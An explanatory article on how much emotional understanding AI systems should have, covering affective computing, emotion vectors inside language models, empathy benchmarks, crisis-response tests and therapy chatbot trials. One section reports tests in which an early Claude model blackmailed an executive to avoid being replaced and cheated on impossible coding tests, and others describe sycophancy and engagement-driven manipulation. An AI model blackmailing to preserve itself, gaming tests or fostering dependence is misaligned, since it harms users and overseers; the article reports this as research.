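# How much emotional understanding an AI system should have

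## What does it mean for an AI system to understand feelings?

In an AI system, emotional understanding is the ability to infer what a person feels, why they feel it, and what they are likely to do or need as a result. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude do this from text. If someone types that their landlord is throwing them out and they can't think straight, the message is strong evidence that they are afraid. Other systems use a person's face, voice or pulse. A system can do this without feeling anything itself, and researchers disagree about whether any machine could feel. People have been asking for about thirty years how much of this ability a system should have and what it should do with it.

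The idea of a computer that understands feelings took its modern form at the MIT Media Lab. In *Affective Computing*, Rosalind Picard (1997) proposed that computers should recognise and express emotions, and in some cases "have" them. She defined affective computing as computing that relates to, arises from or deliberately influences emotion. Computers at the time were "affect-blind", and would keep scrolling text after the user had begun to snore. Picard imagined a computer piano tutor that reads the pupil's face and posture as well as the playing. If the pupil is frustrated and making mistakes, the tutor slows down and offers encouragement. If the pupil looks distressed but plays without errors, the cause may be a sad piece of music or a sticky key, and the tutor may need to ask. The tutor "should not always just try to make the user happy". Picard also argued that computers would need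 emotion-like mechanisms of their own to make good decisions. She cited patients with brain damage who had normal intelligence but too little emotion, and who repeatedly made ruinous choices. A computer could recognise a user's feelings whether or not that argument is correct.

From the start, people have worried that a machine may understand too little about people to be safe with them, or enough to exploit them. Both worries came up in Picard's lecture for the book's publication, which MIT News reported in December 1997 in *Picard lecture explores computers' affective potential*. Picard called reading and adapting to emotional cues critical, and the concerns raised that day included computers that feign emotion to "manipulate or deceive us". A present-day example of the first worry appears in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character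 the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. A user claims to be a nurse and asks about overdoses. The answer is useful to a nurse but could harm someone at risk, and the right reply often depends on context. A system that cannot pick up signs of despair has less context to go on. The second worry appears in *Affective computing provides new frontier in user manipulation*, in which the campaign group Privacy International fears devices that sense their owners' feelings and use subtle cues to steer them.

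Many machines raise neither worry. Picard (1999), in *Affective Computing for HCI*, accepted that some machines are useful as rigid tools and can stay that way.

### Emotions, attitudes and preferences

Suppose a tenant receives an eviction notice and asks a chatbot for help with a letter to the landlord. The tenant is frightened, which is an emotion. The tenant has also resented the landlord since a quarrel over a broken boiler two winters ago, which is an attitude, and would rather keep the flat than win the quarrel, which is a preference. It matters which of these the system recognizes, because the tenant may lose the flat if the letter fully expresses the resentment.

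*What are emotions?* (2005), by the psychologist Klaus Scherer, defines an emotion as an episode in which several systems change together (a person's evaluation of events, bodily state, expression, urge to act and subjective feeling) in response to an event the person judges relevant to a major concern. Emotions are intense and short. They depend on the judgement as much as on the event. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion*, one person reacts to a layoff with anger and another with joy. An attitude is a lasting set of beliefs and dispositions towards a person or thing. It can lie dormant for months, and circumstances often override it. A mood may last for hours or days without any clear cause.

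Scherer defines preferences as stable likes and dislikes of low intensity. Discussions of AI need a broader definition that includes what a person says they would choose, what their behaviour shows they would choose, and what they would choose on reflection. These can conflict, as when the tenant asks for the rudest letter possible in the evening and is glad the next morning that nobody sent it.

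In Scherer's scheme, feeling is only the subjective part of an emotion, and the only way to learn what someone feels is to ask, so "infer" is the right verb for what machines do. Picard made the same point about emotion-sensing technology to the biomedical engineering society IEEE EMBS: "We are not detecting your feelings or your conscious experience." The sensors pick up signals that an emotion may have altered. *Affective computing* (Picard, 2003) reports an early experiment in which a program using four skin sensors, worn by one person over many weeks, told eight emotions apart with 81% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Picard warned against concluding that computers could recognise people's emotions with 80% accuracy. Much of what people feel has no name, and the program only had to choose from a list of eight emotions.

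### Knowing, sharing and caring

Someone who asks whether a chatbot has empathy could mean several things. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person feels. Affective empathy is sharing the feeling, as when a friend reads the tenant's notice and becomes afraid too. Concern is the motivation to help.

In people, recognizing a feeling, sharing it and being concerned for the person who has it occur separately more often than the use of a single word for them suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, a detached recognition that someone is suffering may be enough for concern, without any shared feeling. Sharing the feeling can overwhelm people so much that they focus on their own distress and stop attending to the sufferer. A fraudster who can tell which widower is loneliest has excellent cognitive empathy but no concern for him.

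For an AI system, cognitive empathy is the most straightforward of these to test, since a researcher can compare the system's inference with the person's own report. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that studies of language models increasingly score it separately from affective empathy. Concern is much harder to establish, because a text can show all the signs of it regardless of what produced the text. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), 641 people rated pieces of relationship advice, half written by humans and half by OpenAI's GPT-4. On a five-point scale, GPT-4's texts averaged 4.08 for seeming to detect the reader's emotional state and 4.23 for seeming motivated to engage with empathy, compared with 3.56 and 3.92 for the human texts. The only measure on which GPT-4 had no advantage was whether the writer seemed to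 have felt or lived through something similar.

These are ratings of selected prose. The researchers used the fifty texts on each side that earlier readers had found most human, and GPT-4 had been instructed to sound human. The ratings show that a model can write as though it cared, but they don't establish what, if anything, corresponds to caring inside it.

### How a language model learns

The chatbots in question are large language models, which are networks with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, a model assigns a probability to each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) that might come next. In the first stage of training, the developer runs an enormous body of mostly human writing through the network, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the word that actually followed more probable. No one teaches the network about fear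 directly, but human writing is full of it, and a network will predict a character's next line better if it can infer from her first lines that she has just lost her home. The network therefore develops some ability to infer feelings as it learns to write, and researchers can now look for traces of that ability inside the models.

A network trained only to predict text continues a message but does not necessarily answer it. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning, which means training it further on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. People then compare two replies to the same message and mark the better one. From many such judgements, the developer derives a score for new replies, called the training signal or reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers can also use written principles at this stage. *Anthropic Publishes New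 Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reported that Anthropic uses its constitution both to generate artificial training text and to rank responses.

*Artificial Emotion*, a survey of the field by Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), points out a gap in this procedure when it is applied to emotional conversation. The model learns which phrases raters scored highly but never learns whether a comforting reply comforted anyone, and the rater is usually not the person who needed comfort.

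### Four quantities that can vary separately

It helps to distinguish what an AI system infers about feelings, what it remembers, what it expresses, and what its developers train it to achieve, because an "emotionally intelligent" system might be strong in one respect and entirely lacking in another.

People tend to infer a feeling and react to it together, but machines can do either alone. Picard's 2003 article gives the example of the Macintosh, which for years displayed a smile whenever it started up successfully, without inferring anything about the user's feelings. Microsoft's animated paperclip, an on-screen helper in its Office programs, was worse because it would show joy right after annoying people. It is just as easy to build a system that infers panic from a message and replies in its usual even tone, only more briefly. Warmth is a form of expression. Scherer classes it with politeness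 and coldness as an interpersonal stance, a style that people adopt towards one another, sometimes strategically. A chatbot's warmth signals friendliness, care and closeness, and a developer can add more of it without improving the system's understanding of anyone's feelings.

Memory is often a separate component. A chatbot may infer a great deal during one conversation and retain none of it for the next, unless its developer adds a store of past exchanges. One design that Li and colleagues describe gives each stored memory two numerical codes, one for its meaning and one for its emotional tone, and can search by either. Removing the emotional code would change which memories the system retrieves, but not how the model interprets the current message.

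A system's purpose can change while everything else about it stays the same. Picard's piano tutor could use a pupil's frustration to choose a better exercise. A tutor built to keep the pupil cheerful, or to keep the pupil paying, could use the same reading. All three would involve sentiment-tracking, which means continuously estimating a person's feelings or attitudes and using the estimates to choose what to do next.

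In *Affective Sensors, Privacy, and Ethical Contracts*, Reynolds and Picard treat three of the designer's choices as ethical decisions: which emotions a system recognises, how the results are used, and who can see them. Access matters most when the system has memory, because a record of someone's distress can reach other people long after the distress has passed.

A developer can set these quantities separately, but changing one may also change another. Askell and colleagues believe that training a model in even a narrow behaviour often changes its character more broadly. They fear, for example, that a model taught always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even where this does the user no good, might generalise to caring more about covering itself than about the person. This is a developer's working view, offered without an experiment, but it is relevant to any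 attempt at partial understanding, meaning emotional understanding that someone has deliberately limited in what the system infers, remembers, expresses or optimises.

### One letter, four systems

In a jumbled message, the tenant from the earlier example writes that the notice came today, the landlord is a crook and there are two children in the flat, then asks for something to be written. Four imaginary systems receive this message.

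The first ignores the feeling. It picks out the task and writes a correct formal letter, a page and a half long, with eight blanks to fill in. The letter includes the line about the landlord being a crook, because the tenant supplied it. None of this is hostile or dishonest, but a frightened person may not get through eight blanks, and an unfinished letter is no use if the notice sets a deadline for replying.

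The second infers that the tenant is scared and overloaded, and changes the help accordingly. It asks only for the date on the notice, since that decides what is urgent. It drafts four calm sentences, leaves out the insult and explains why, and suggests a tenants' advice service. Its only emotional remark might be half a line saying that this is a hard thing to come home to. It infers a lot about the tenant's feelings but says little about them, and it doesn't need to store anything once the letter is done. Askell and colleagues describe a close parallel, in which a user says that their boss will fire them unless some code gets fixed. They write that Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it, which leaves the decision to Claude's judgement.

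The third system stores the feeling and mirrors it. It opens with alarm to match the tenant's, agrees that the landlord is a crook, and writes a letter that carries some of the tenant's anger. It also saves a note that the tenant is anxious about housing and hates the landlord. A week later, when the tenant asks for a soup recipe, the system begins by asking about the eviction. Some people would be touched by that and others unsettled, but the note exists either way. The letter is the more serious problem, because it serves the tenant's attitude at the expense of the tenant's preference.

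The fourth system acts to keep the tenant attached. Its developers trained it on a signal that rises when users come back, and frightened users often come back if each conversation brings some relief but resolves little. So it reassures the tenant at length, leaves the letter nearly finished, proposes another talk before bed, and never mentions the advice service or the sister the tenant brought up in the second message. This can happen without any engineer planning it, as long as such replies tended to precede return visits during training. The third and fourth systems differ in what their training rewards, but on the first evening they might send the same message word for word, in which case a reader of the transcript could not tell them apart.

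Three kinds of failure appear in these replies. Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests, as when a system assures the tenant that the notice is surely invalid. Manipulation is influencing people in ways that bypass or exploit their judgement instead of informing it. Changing how someone feels is not manipulation in itself. Picard's 2003 article contrasts calming a shouting boss by giving him new information, which is ordinary decency, with secretly detecting his anger and using it for bad ends.

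Emotional dependence is continued reliance on a system for emotional needs when this harms the person or does not benefit them. The definition allows for a good deal of harmless reliance, and Askell and colleagues describe acceptable reliance as the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". A tenant who returns for help with another letter would probably endorse doing so, but might not endorse having stopped ringing their sister because the chatbot is always available.

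## How do today's models read human feelings, and how accurately?

Before it could write its four-sentence letter, the imaginary system had to infer from the tenant's jumbled message that the tenant was scared. Real language models learn to make such inferences without anyone setting out to teach them. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes an early and very simple case. The researchers trained a network only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without telling it which reviews were favourable. The value of one of the network's 4,096 units rose and fell with the mood of the review. Using that unit alone, the researchers could classify film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy, and using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.9%. When they fixed the unit at its positive or negative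 end, the network mostly wrote praise or complaints to match.

The mood of a review helps predict its next words, and a character's circumstances help predict her next line. Predicting the text of novels, letters and forum arguments requires finer distinctions than good and bad. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a plain-language summary of the company's research, gives the example of guilt and vindication.

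### From 205,200 stories to 171 emotion vectors

That summary draws on the most detailed study so far of how a large model represents emotions. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026) examined Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a model processes text, it holds a long list of numbers for each word, called activations, and revises the list layer by layer. The researchers wanted to know which patterns in these numbers go with which emotions.

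The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had the model write twelve short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice, for a total of 205,200 stories. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through what characters did, said and noticed. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion, starting at the fiftieth word fragment of each story, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

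An average over the fear stories contains much besides fear, such as whatever the model represents about English or short fiction. So the researchers subtracted the average across all the emotions to get $v_e = \bar{a}_e - \bar{a}$, where $\bar{a}_e$ is the average for emotion $e$ and $\bar{a}$ is the overall average. This gave them the direction in which fear stories differ from the rest. Some of that difference might still have nothing to do with emotion, so they ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the main directions in which its activations varied (enough to account for half the variation), and removed those directions from every $v_e$. The result is an emotion vector. To look for fear in a new text, they measured how far the activations pointed along the fear vector.

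A vector of this kind might only detect alarming words. To check, the researchers used a message in which a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and varied only the dose. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. In a harder version, the user cheerfully says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. When the dose was 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, the "terrified" vector was more active in the model's later layers, even though the user expressed no fear.

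This is good evidence that the model combines the number with its context. The emotion vector also responded to the danger of the situation even though the user felt fine, so an emotion vector doesn't simply measure the user's mood.

### Whose feeling, and for how long

Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which they varied the two speakers' emotions independently, and found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's. The two sets are nearly orthogonal, so a reading along one gives almost no information about the other. The vectors were much the same when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", so neither set is specific to the user or the assistant. The model seems to represent a user's distress with the same representations it uses for a character in a novel.

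The vectors are also local, meaning they track the emotion relevant to the next few words rather than keeping a lasting record of how anyone feels. If a message mentions a frightened sister and a calm friend, and a later "her" refers to the friend, the calm vector becomes active again and the fear vector stays low. This suggests that the model retrieves the emotion when it is needed. To search for a lasting state, the researchers trained a classifier to identify which of fifteen emotions a speaker felt, even when the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. On conversations like those it was trained on, its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83%, against 7% for guessing. It failed on ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotion in them. A lasting state might still exist in a form these methods miss.

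If the local picture is right, the only record of the tenant's mood is the conversation itself. A developer who wanted a model to disregard the tenant's fear from ten messages ago would then have to remove those messages.

### Is this peculiar to Claude?

Two groups have repeated parts of the study on models whose internal numbers are public. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) applied the same procedure to the base form of Google's Gemma 2 27B, before any training as an assistant. In both Claude and Gemma, the direction along which the emotion vectors differ most runs roughly from unpleasant to pleasant, a dimension psychologists call valence. Its correlation with people's ratings of the emotions was 0.81 in Claude and 0.72 in Gemma. The correlation was already 0.48 in the fixed codes that Gemma assigns to individual word fragments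 before it processes any context.

The evidence for arousal, the difference between intense emotions and quiet ones, is weaker. Hollowell found it only in the later layers and with the full list of 171 emotions, and declined to count it as replicated. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested two much smaller models and found valence in both, with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. Their arousal correlations depended on which model had written the stories, reaching at most 0.45 with one set and 0.21 with the other. All of this work examines how models represent emotion in machine-written fiction, and real distress may look different.

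A base model with no assistant training already has most of the structure in its emotion representations, so assistant training can't be the source of it. Fine-tuning changes when the representations become active. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude before and after fine-tuning, using the same vectors for both. The fine-tuned model had more activity along "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" and less along "playful" and "exuberant". In one test message, a user said they had stopped talking to most people because only the AI really listened. The earlier version replied that it was honoured and suggested ways to feel understood by others "while maintaining our special connection", whereas the fine-tuned version said plainly that it was concerned.

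### Changing the model's own state

The evidence above concerns inference, but the same study also used steering to test whether the vectors affect what the model does. Steering adds a vector to the model's activations, or subtracts it, while the model works. Other researchers have used this technique in a trial on people's attachment to chatbots.

One test message came from someone who believed that their paintings predicted the future and was now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude disagreed politely, asked how many paintings had not come true, and suggested sealing a dated one in front of a witness. When the researchers added the "loving" vector, Claude suggested that the user might have extraordinary intuition and called the paintings a profound gift. When they subtracted it, the reply was just as sceptical as the unsteered one but blunter. Subtracting "calm" produced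 swearing and an order, in capitals, to see a psychiatrist immediately. Across all the test messages of this kind, adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased sycophancy, and subtracting them reduced it but made the replies harsher.

The experiment altered the model's own emotion-like state. It did not compare models that understood the painter better or worse, so it doesn't show that a model flatters people because it understands their feelings too well.

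The same goes for the study's most widely reported results. In one test scenario, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero. Anthropic notes that the released model rarely resorts to blackmail. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time with "desperate" strongly subtracted and about 70% of the time with it strongly added. Its written reasoning sometimes stayed composed while it cheated. The researchers call these states functional emotions, meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on those of emotional people, and do not claim that the model feels anything.

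### Showing people what a model infers about them

If researchers can read such representations, users could in principle see them too. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a dashboard built for an older open model, Llama 2 Chat 13B. It displayed the model's running estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status next to the chat and let users correct them, but it did not cover emotion.

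To build it, the researchers had language models play various users, and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to recover each attribute from the activations. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on similar invented conversations. With 19 real people, accuracy across age, gender and education was 78% after six turns of conversation. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was lower for women (59%) than for men (70%).

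The estimates influenced the answers. The model offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers set the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights. One participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and got eight days after moving the same setting to low. A woman who found that she received better answers as a "male" user said it made her sad. Five of the nineteen participants were uncomfortable seeing what the system had inferred, but the participants as a group strongly wanted to see it. One preferred a visible and adjustable user model to an invisible one.

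The 2026 work on Claude makes a similar panel for feelings conceivable, since the other speaker's emotion has its own readable direction. It also shows how such a panel could mislead. A local reading would change from phrase to phrase, and a classifier that works on invented dialogues may fail on real text. Hollowell found that at least 52% of the emotion vectors in Gemma peaked on text fragments that carry no concept of their own, so highlighting the "most fearful" word in a message would often highlight something meaningless. Sofroniew and colleagues propose a different use, in which developers monitor the model's own state and check its output more closely when desperation spikes.

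### Tests with right answers

Psychologists measure people's emotional intelligence with short scenarios and multiple-choice answers. In one, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports how six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored on five such tests. The models averaged 81%, while the people in the test creators' original trials averaged 56%. Every model beat the human average by more than one standard deviation.

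The models might have seen three of the tests in training, because the full items are available online, but that probably doesn't fully explain their scores. The models scored 86% on a fourth test, on regulating one's own emotions at work, whose items are under copyright and could not be printed by the researchers. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, which 467 people found about as difficult as the originals overall.

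In Alfonso's case, the right answer follows from a psychological theory about which kinds of events produce which emotions. In other tests, it comes from a panel of experts or a theory of conflict management. A high score therefore shows that a model knows what psychologists expect people to feel and do, which is a large part of cognitive empathy. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise found that large models scored higher than people, including psychology students, on tests of cognitive empathy. The models scored lower on affective empathy, though it's unclear what such a score means for a system that may share no feelings.

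Models score lower on harder tests. For *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 480 items in English and Chinese and tested nine models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. No model scored above 38% in English on emotions that a character conceals, though newer models may well do better. In a typical failure, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature, and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models labelled the colleague's feeling as aggrieved, but the intended answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. A reader could reasonably agree with the models. The colleague is fictional and has no feelings beyond those the writer intended, so some of the "errors" may be differences of interpretation.

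To check whether a reading of someone's feelings is correct, you have to ask that person. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions, if any, each of their own posts expressed. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. The researchers scored these labels with F1, a measure that is 1 when a labeller finds all of the writer's emotions and adds no others. The models scored 0.40, people of the writer's own age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and people who differed from the writer on at least two of these scored 0.28.

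The models did better because they found more of the emotions that authors reported (50%, against 29% for the better group of people). The emotions they named were correct about 38% of the time, which was no better than people managed. These models dated from 2023 and 2024 and worked from a single post at a time. Still, the result shows that a system with "human-level" emotion recognition can be wrong about the author most of the time, because human labellers are too.

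### Why faces are weak evidence

Reading emotion through a camera is an older and more contentious problem. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not nearly reliably enough to infer the emotion from the expression. Barrett has estimated that people scowl in less than 30% of angry episodes. They also scowl when they are concentrating or have heard a bad joke. Expressions vary across cultures and situations, and between people in the same situation. Even a camera system that detected scowls perfectly would miss most anger and would mistake some people's concentration for anger.

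*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), by Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues, is the best-known later evidence on the other side. They used a neural network to analyse six million videos from 144 countries, and found that sixteen kinds of expression tended to accompany similar situations, with about 70% of the pattern shared across twelve regions of the world. This counts against the idea that facial expressions are mostly local convention. It is weaker support for emotion-recognition products, because the network learned its categories from human raters and nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. A tendency across millions of videos can also be too weak to support a judgement about what one employee feels at a given moment.

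Text is also imperfect evidence of feelings, as the social media posts show. But it often includes the person's own account of what happened and why it matters to them, and a chatbot can ask them for more detail.

### From a test to a conversation

A multiple-choice test doesn't let the model ask questions. It also supplies a short list of emotions and ends once the model picks one. In a conversation, the model has to notice that a feeling is relevant, decide whether to mention it, and deal with the consequences of a wrong guess. Lv and colleagues measured some of this by comparing pairs of models' replies in open-ended emotional dialogue. GPT-5, among the best at the test questions, came last of the nine models in Chinese and eighth in English. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a lower test score, came first in English and won nearly 99% of its decided comparisons with GPT-5. In one case, a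 woman said her husband had come late to their anniversary dinner without a gift, though he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then moved on to communication frameworks and a list of options.

GPT-5 probably had not misread her. It failed in what it expressed, and being better at naming emotions would not have fixed that. Preferences between replies also don't show that anyone was better off afterwards. *HEART* (2026), which compared models with people in emotional support dialogues, found that leading models agreed with human evaluators about 78.7% of the time when judging empathy. But the models' own replies relied on a warm, fluent style, while people used a wider range of strategies and inferred more from context.

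### What a developer could leave out

Some kinds of emotional inference are optional. A chatbot doesn't need a camera, microphone or pulse sensor to help with a letter, and it loses little without them, since faces are weak evidence of emotion. The European Union restricts emotion recognition from such bodily signals in workplaces and schools. Developers can just as easily leave out a separate program that labels each message "anxious" or "angry", and any file that would store those labels.

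Language models infer feelings internally as they process text. This ability appeared in a network trained only on product reviews, and it appears in base models, which haven't been trained to be assistants. Part of it is already present in the representations of single words. A model uses the same emotional representations for users, fictional characters and the assistant itself, so removing them to protect users' privacy would probably also damage its understanding of stories, quarrels and the cheerful message about 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol. This conclusion is well supported but untested, because none of these studies tried to remove all of these representations and measure the damage.

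Forbidding the model to mention feelings would not stop it from inferring them either. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model to suppress emotional expression might only teach it to conceal what it represents. This warning concerns the model's own states, and they have not tested it, but in their programming example a representation of desperation affected the model's behaviour while its text stayed composed.

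With text, the practical limits apply to what happens after a system infers a feeling. They can cover whether anything extracts the feeling as a label, how long the label lasts, who sees it, and which decisions it may influence. A system within these limits could still infer that the tenant is frightened and shorten the letter, without storing the label "anxious about housing".

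## Does an AI that responds to feelings help people?

A chatbot that misses a feeling can answer a question correctly and still put someone in danger. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots in the role of therapist with ten messages, two for each of five psychiatric symptoms. In one, the writer has just lost their job and then asks a factual question whose answer could help someone plan a suicide. Many people lose jobs or ask such questions for ordinary reasons, but the combination should make a listener hold back the facts and ask how the person is.

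OpenAI's GPT-4o replied that it was sorry about the job and that this sounded really tough, then gave the facts. When the researchers placed the same message after part of a real therapy transcript, GPT-4o advised contacting a mental health professional but still gave the facts. Both replies were sympathetic, and the second showed some sign of recognition. Another test message came from someone who believed they were dead, and a bot on a commercial therapy platform sympathised with their "difficult feelings after passing away".

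The models responded appropriately to the messages about suicide around 80% of the time. For delusions, GPT-4o and the largest Llama model did so about 45% of the time. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time overall. The test was small, with only ten messages, and a message inserted into an unrelated transcript may read oddly. On the other hand, the researchers helped the models by first giving them a summary of clinical guidelines, which ordinary users don't do.

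### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

Newer models do much better. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants released since May 2024. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

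Many of the remaining failures occurred when users expressed distress through a practical request, such as help with a farewell note or a story that seemed to be about their own death. In *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026), Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said, "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task." Responses to the job-loss message showed the same weakness.

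*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) scored recognition and action separately. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they also revised a machine-written checklist of what a good reply should do. Three language models marked the replies of 25 models against these checklists. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for identifying the crisis and 85.2% of those for compassion, but 70.3% of those for directing the person to help and 46.0% of those for de-escalation. Several models scored above 85% on compassion and below 50% on de-escalation, a pattern the researchers call "warmth without intervention".

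Even when a model met every identification criterion, it missed at least one recommended step towards help 35.3% of the time. The researchers examined 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, so the guidance was usually incomplete or generic rather than absent. Longer replies also scored higher, partly because they have more room to satisfy a checklist.

The models may have lost some marks because they apply different standards. The researchers showed each model its own failed reply and one that met the missed criterion, without labelling either, and asked which was the better message to send. About 85% of the lost marks came from cases where the model did not choose the reply that met the criterion, although it could identify that reply after reading the criterion. When the missing step concerned help, 39.4% of the models' explanations gave reasons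 for leaving it out. Rein and colleagues do not settle whether the criteria or the models' judgments are right.

Crude filters are a poor substitute for recognizing how a user feels. One model's service returned an empty reply in 34.2% of conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those where the user was planning suicide.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) found that models differ most in whether they ask questions. The study ran 125 model configurations through conversations of up to 20 turns with 200 simulated patients. Configurations averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement and 79.9 for exploring the risk, where scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. A chatbot can ask questions when an inference is doubtful, but the weakest configurations offered support without finding out what they needed to know. GPT-4o both played the patients and marked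 the conversations, though its marks matched the clinicians' consensus 94.2% of the time.

Most older research is less demanding than this. According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, most studies send a chatbot one researcher-written message and grade the reply. Another 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, found that general-purpose chatbots misjudged intermediate risk in particular, where the signs are mixed and a follow-up question would be most useful.

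### Do people get better?

Unlike these tests, clinical trials follow real people to see how they fare. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial of a generative therapy chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks with a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), depressive symptoms among Therabot's users fell by 51% on average, and users trusted it about as much as they would a mental health professional.

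Some of that 51% would have happened anyway, since people on waiting lists often improve too. The better measure is the effect size, the difference between the groups divided by the spread of scores. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent*, a paper about a different chatbot, gives Therabot's effect sizes as 0.627 to 0.903 across the conditions, a substantial benefit for four weeks of text messages.

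The trial also had safeguards that most chatbot users lack. Moore and colleagues point out that it excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, used a second model to monitor for crises, and had clinicians read every message Therabot sent so they could correct mistakes. The results therefore provide little evidence about how an unsupervised chatbot would affect the people at greatest risk.

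The Therabot trial also can't show that emotional understanding produced the benefit. *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, the National Elf Service's summary of the trial, lists three possible explanations from Heinz and colleagues: established methods of psychotherapy, access at any hour, and open-ended, personal dialogue. Therabot users got all three and people on the waiting list got none, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

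In a larger trial, researchers in Israel randomly assigned distressed university students to twelve weeks with an AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list (*Efficacy of a conversational AI agent for psychiatric symptoms*, 2026). ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that, among the 995 students, anxiety scores in the AI group ended 2.17 points lower than in group therapy and 2.15 points lower than on the waiting list. Of the students in the AI group who began with clinical levels of anxiety, 57.9% no longer had them at the end.

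The two differences are almost equal, so group therapy did no better against anxiety than waiting did. Beating a treatment that wasn't working for anxiety is less impressive than beating an effective one, though the AI's benefit over the waiting list still counts. According to the news release on EurekAlert!, people were also involved here, with a human support team on call around the clock and alerted to signs of acute distress. Another 2026 paper on the same kind of three-way comparison, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes*, reports no significant effect of either treatment on post-traumatic stress.

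In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 185 adults to a chatbot built on solution-focused therapy, plain ChatGPT, or questionnaires alone. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with questionnaires alone, and the difference between them was negligible (effect size 0.03). Neither had a significant effect on anxiety or well-being. A pilot of this size could miss a modest difference between the two chatbots, but the results do not support the idea that the benefit came from the specialised design.

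Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, find a similar pattern. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression symptoms* covers chatbots that teach people to examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. It found an effect size of 0.40 on depression in ten studies and essentially none on anxiety in eight. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* (Hang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 trials with 1,737 participants. It found an effect size of 0.36 on depression, and none on generalised anxiety after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

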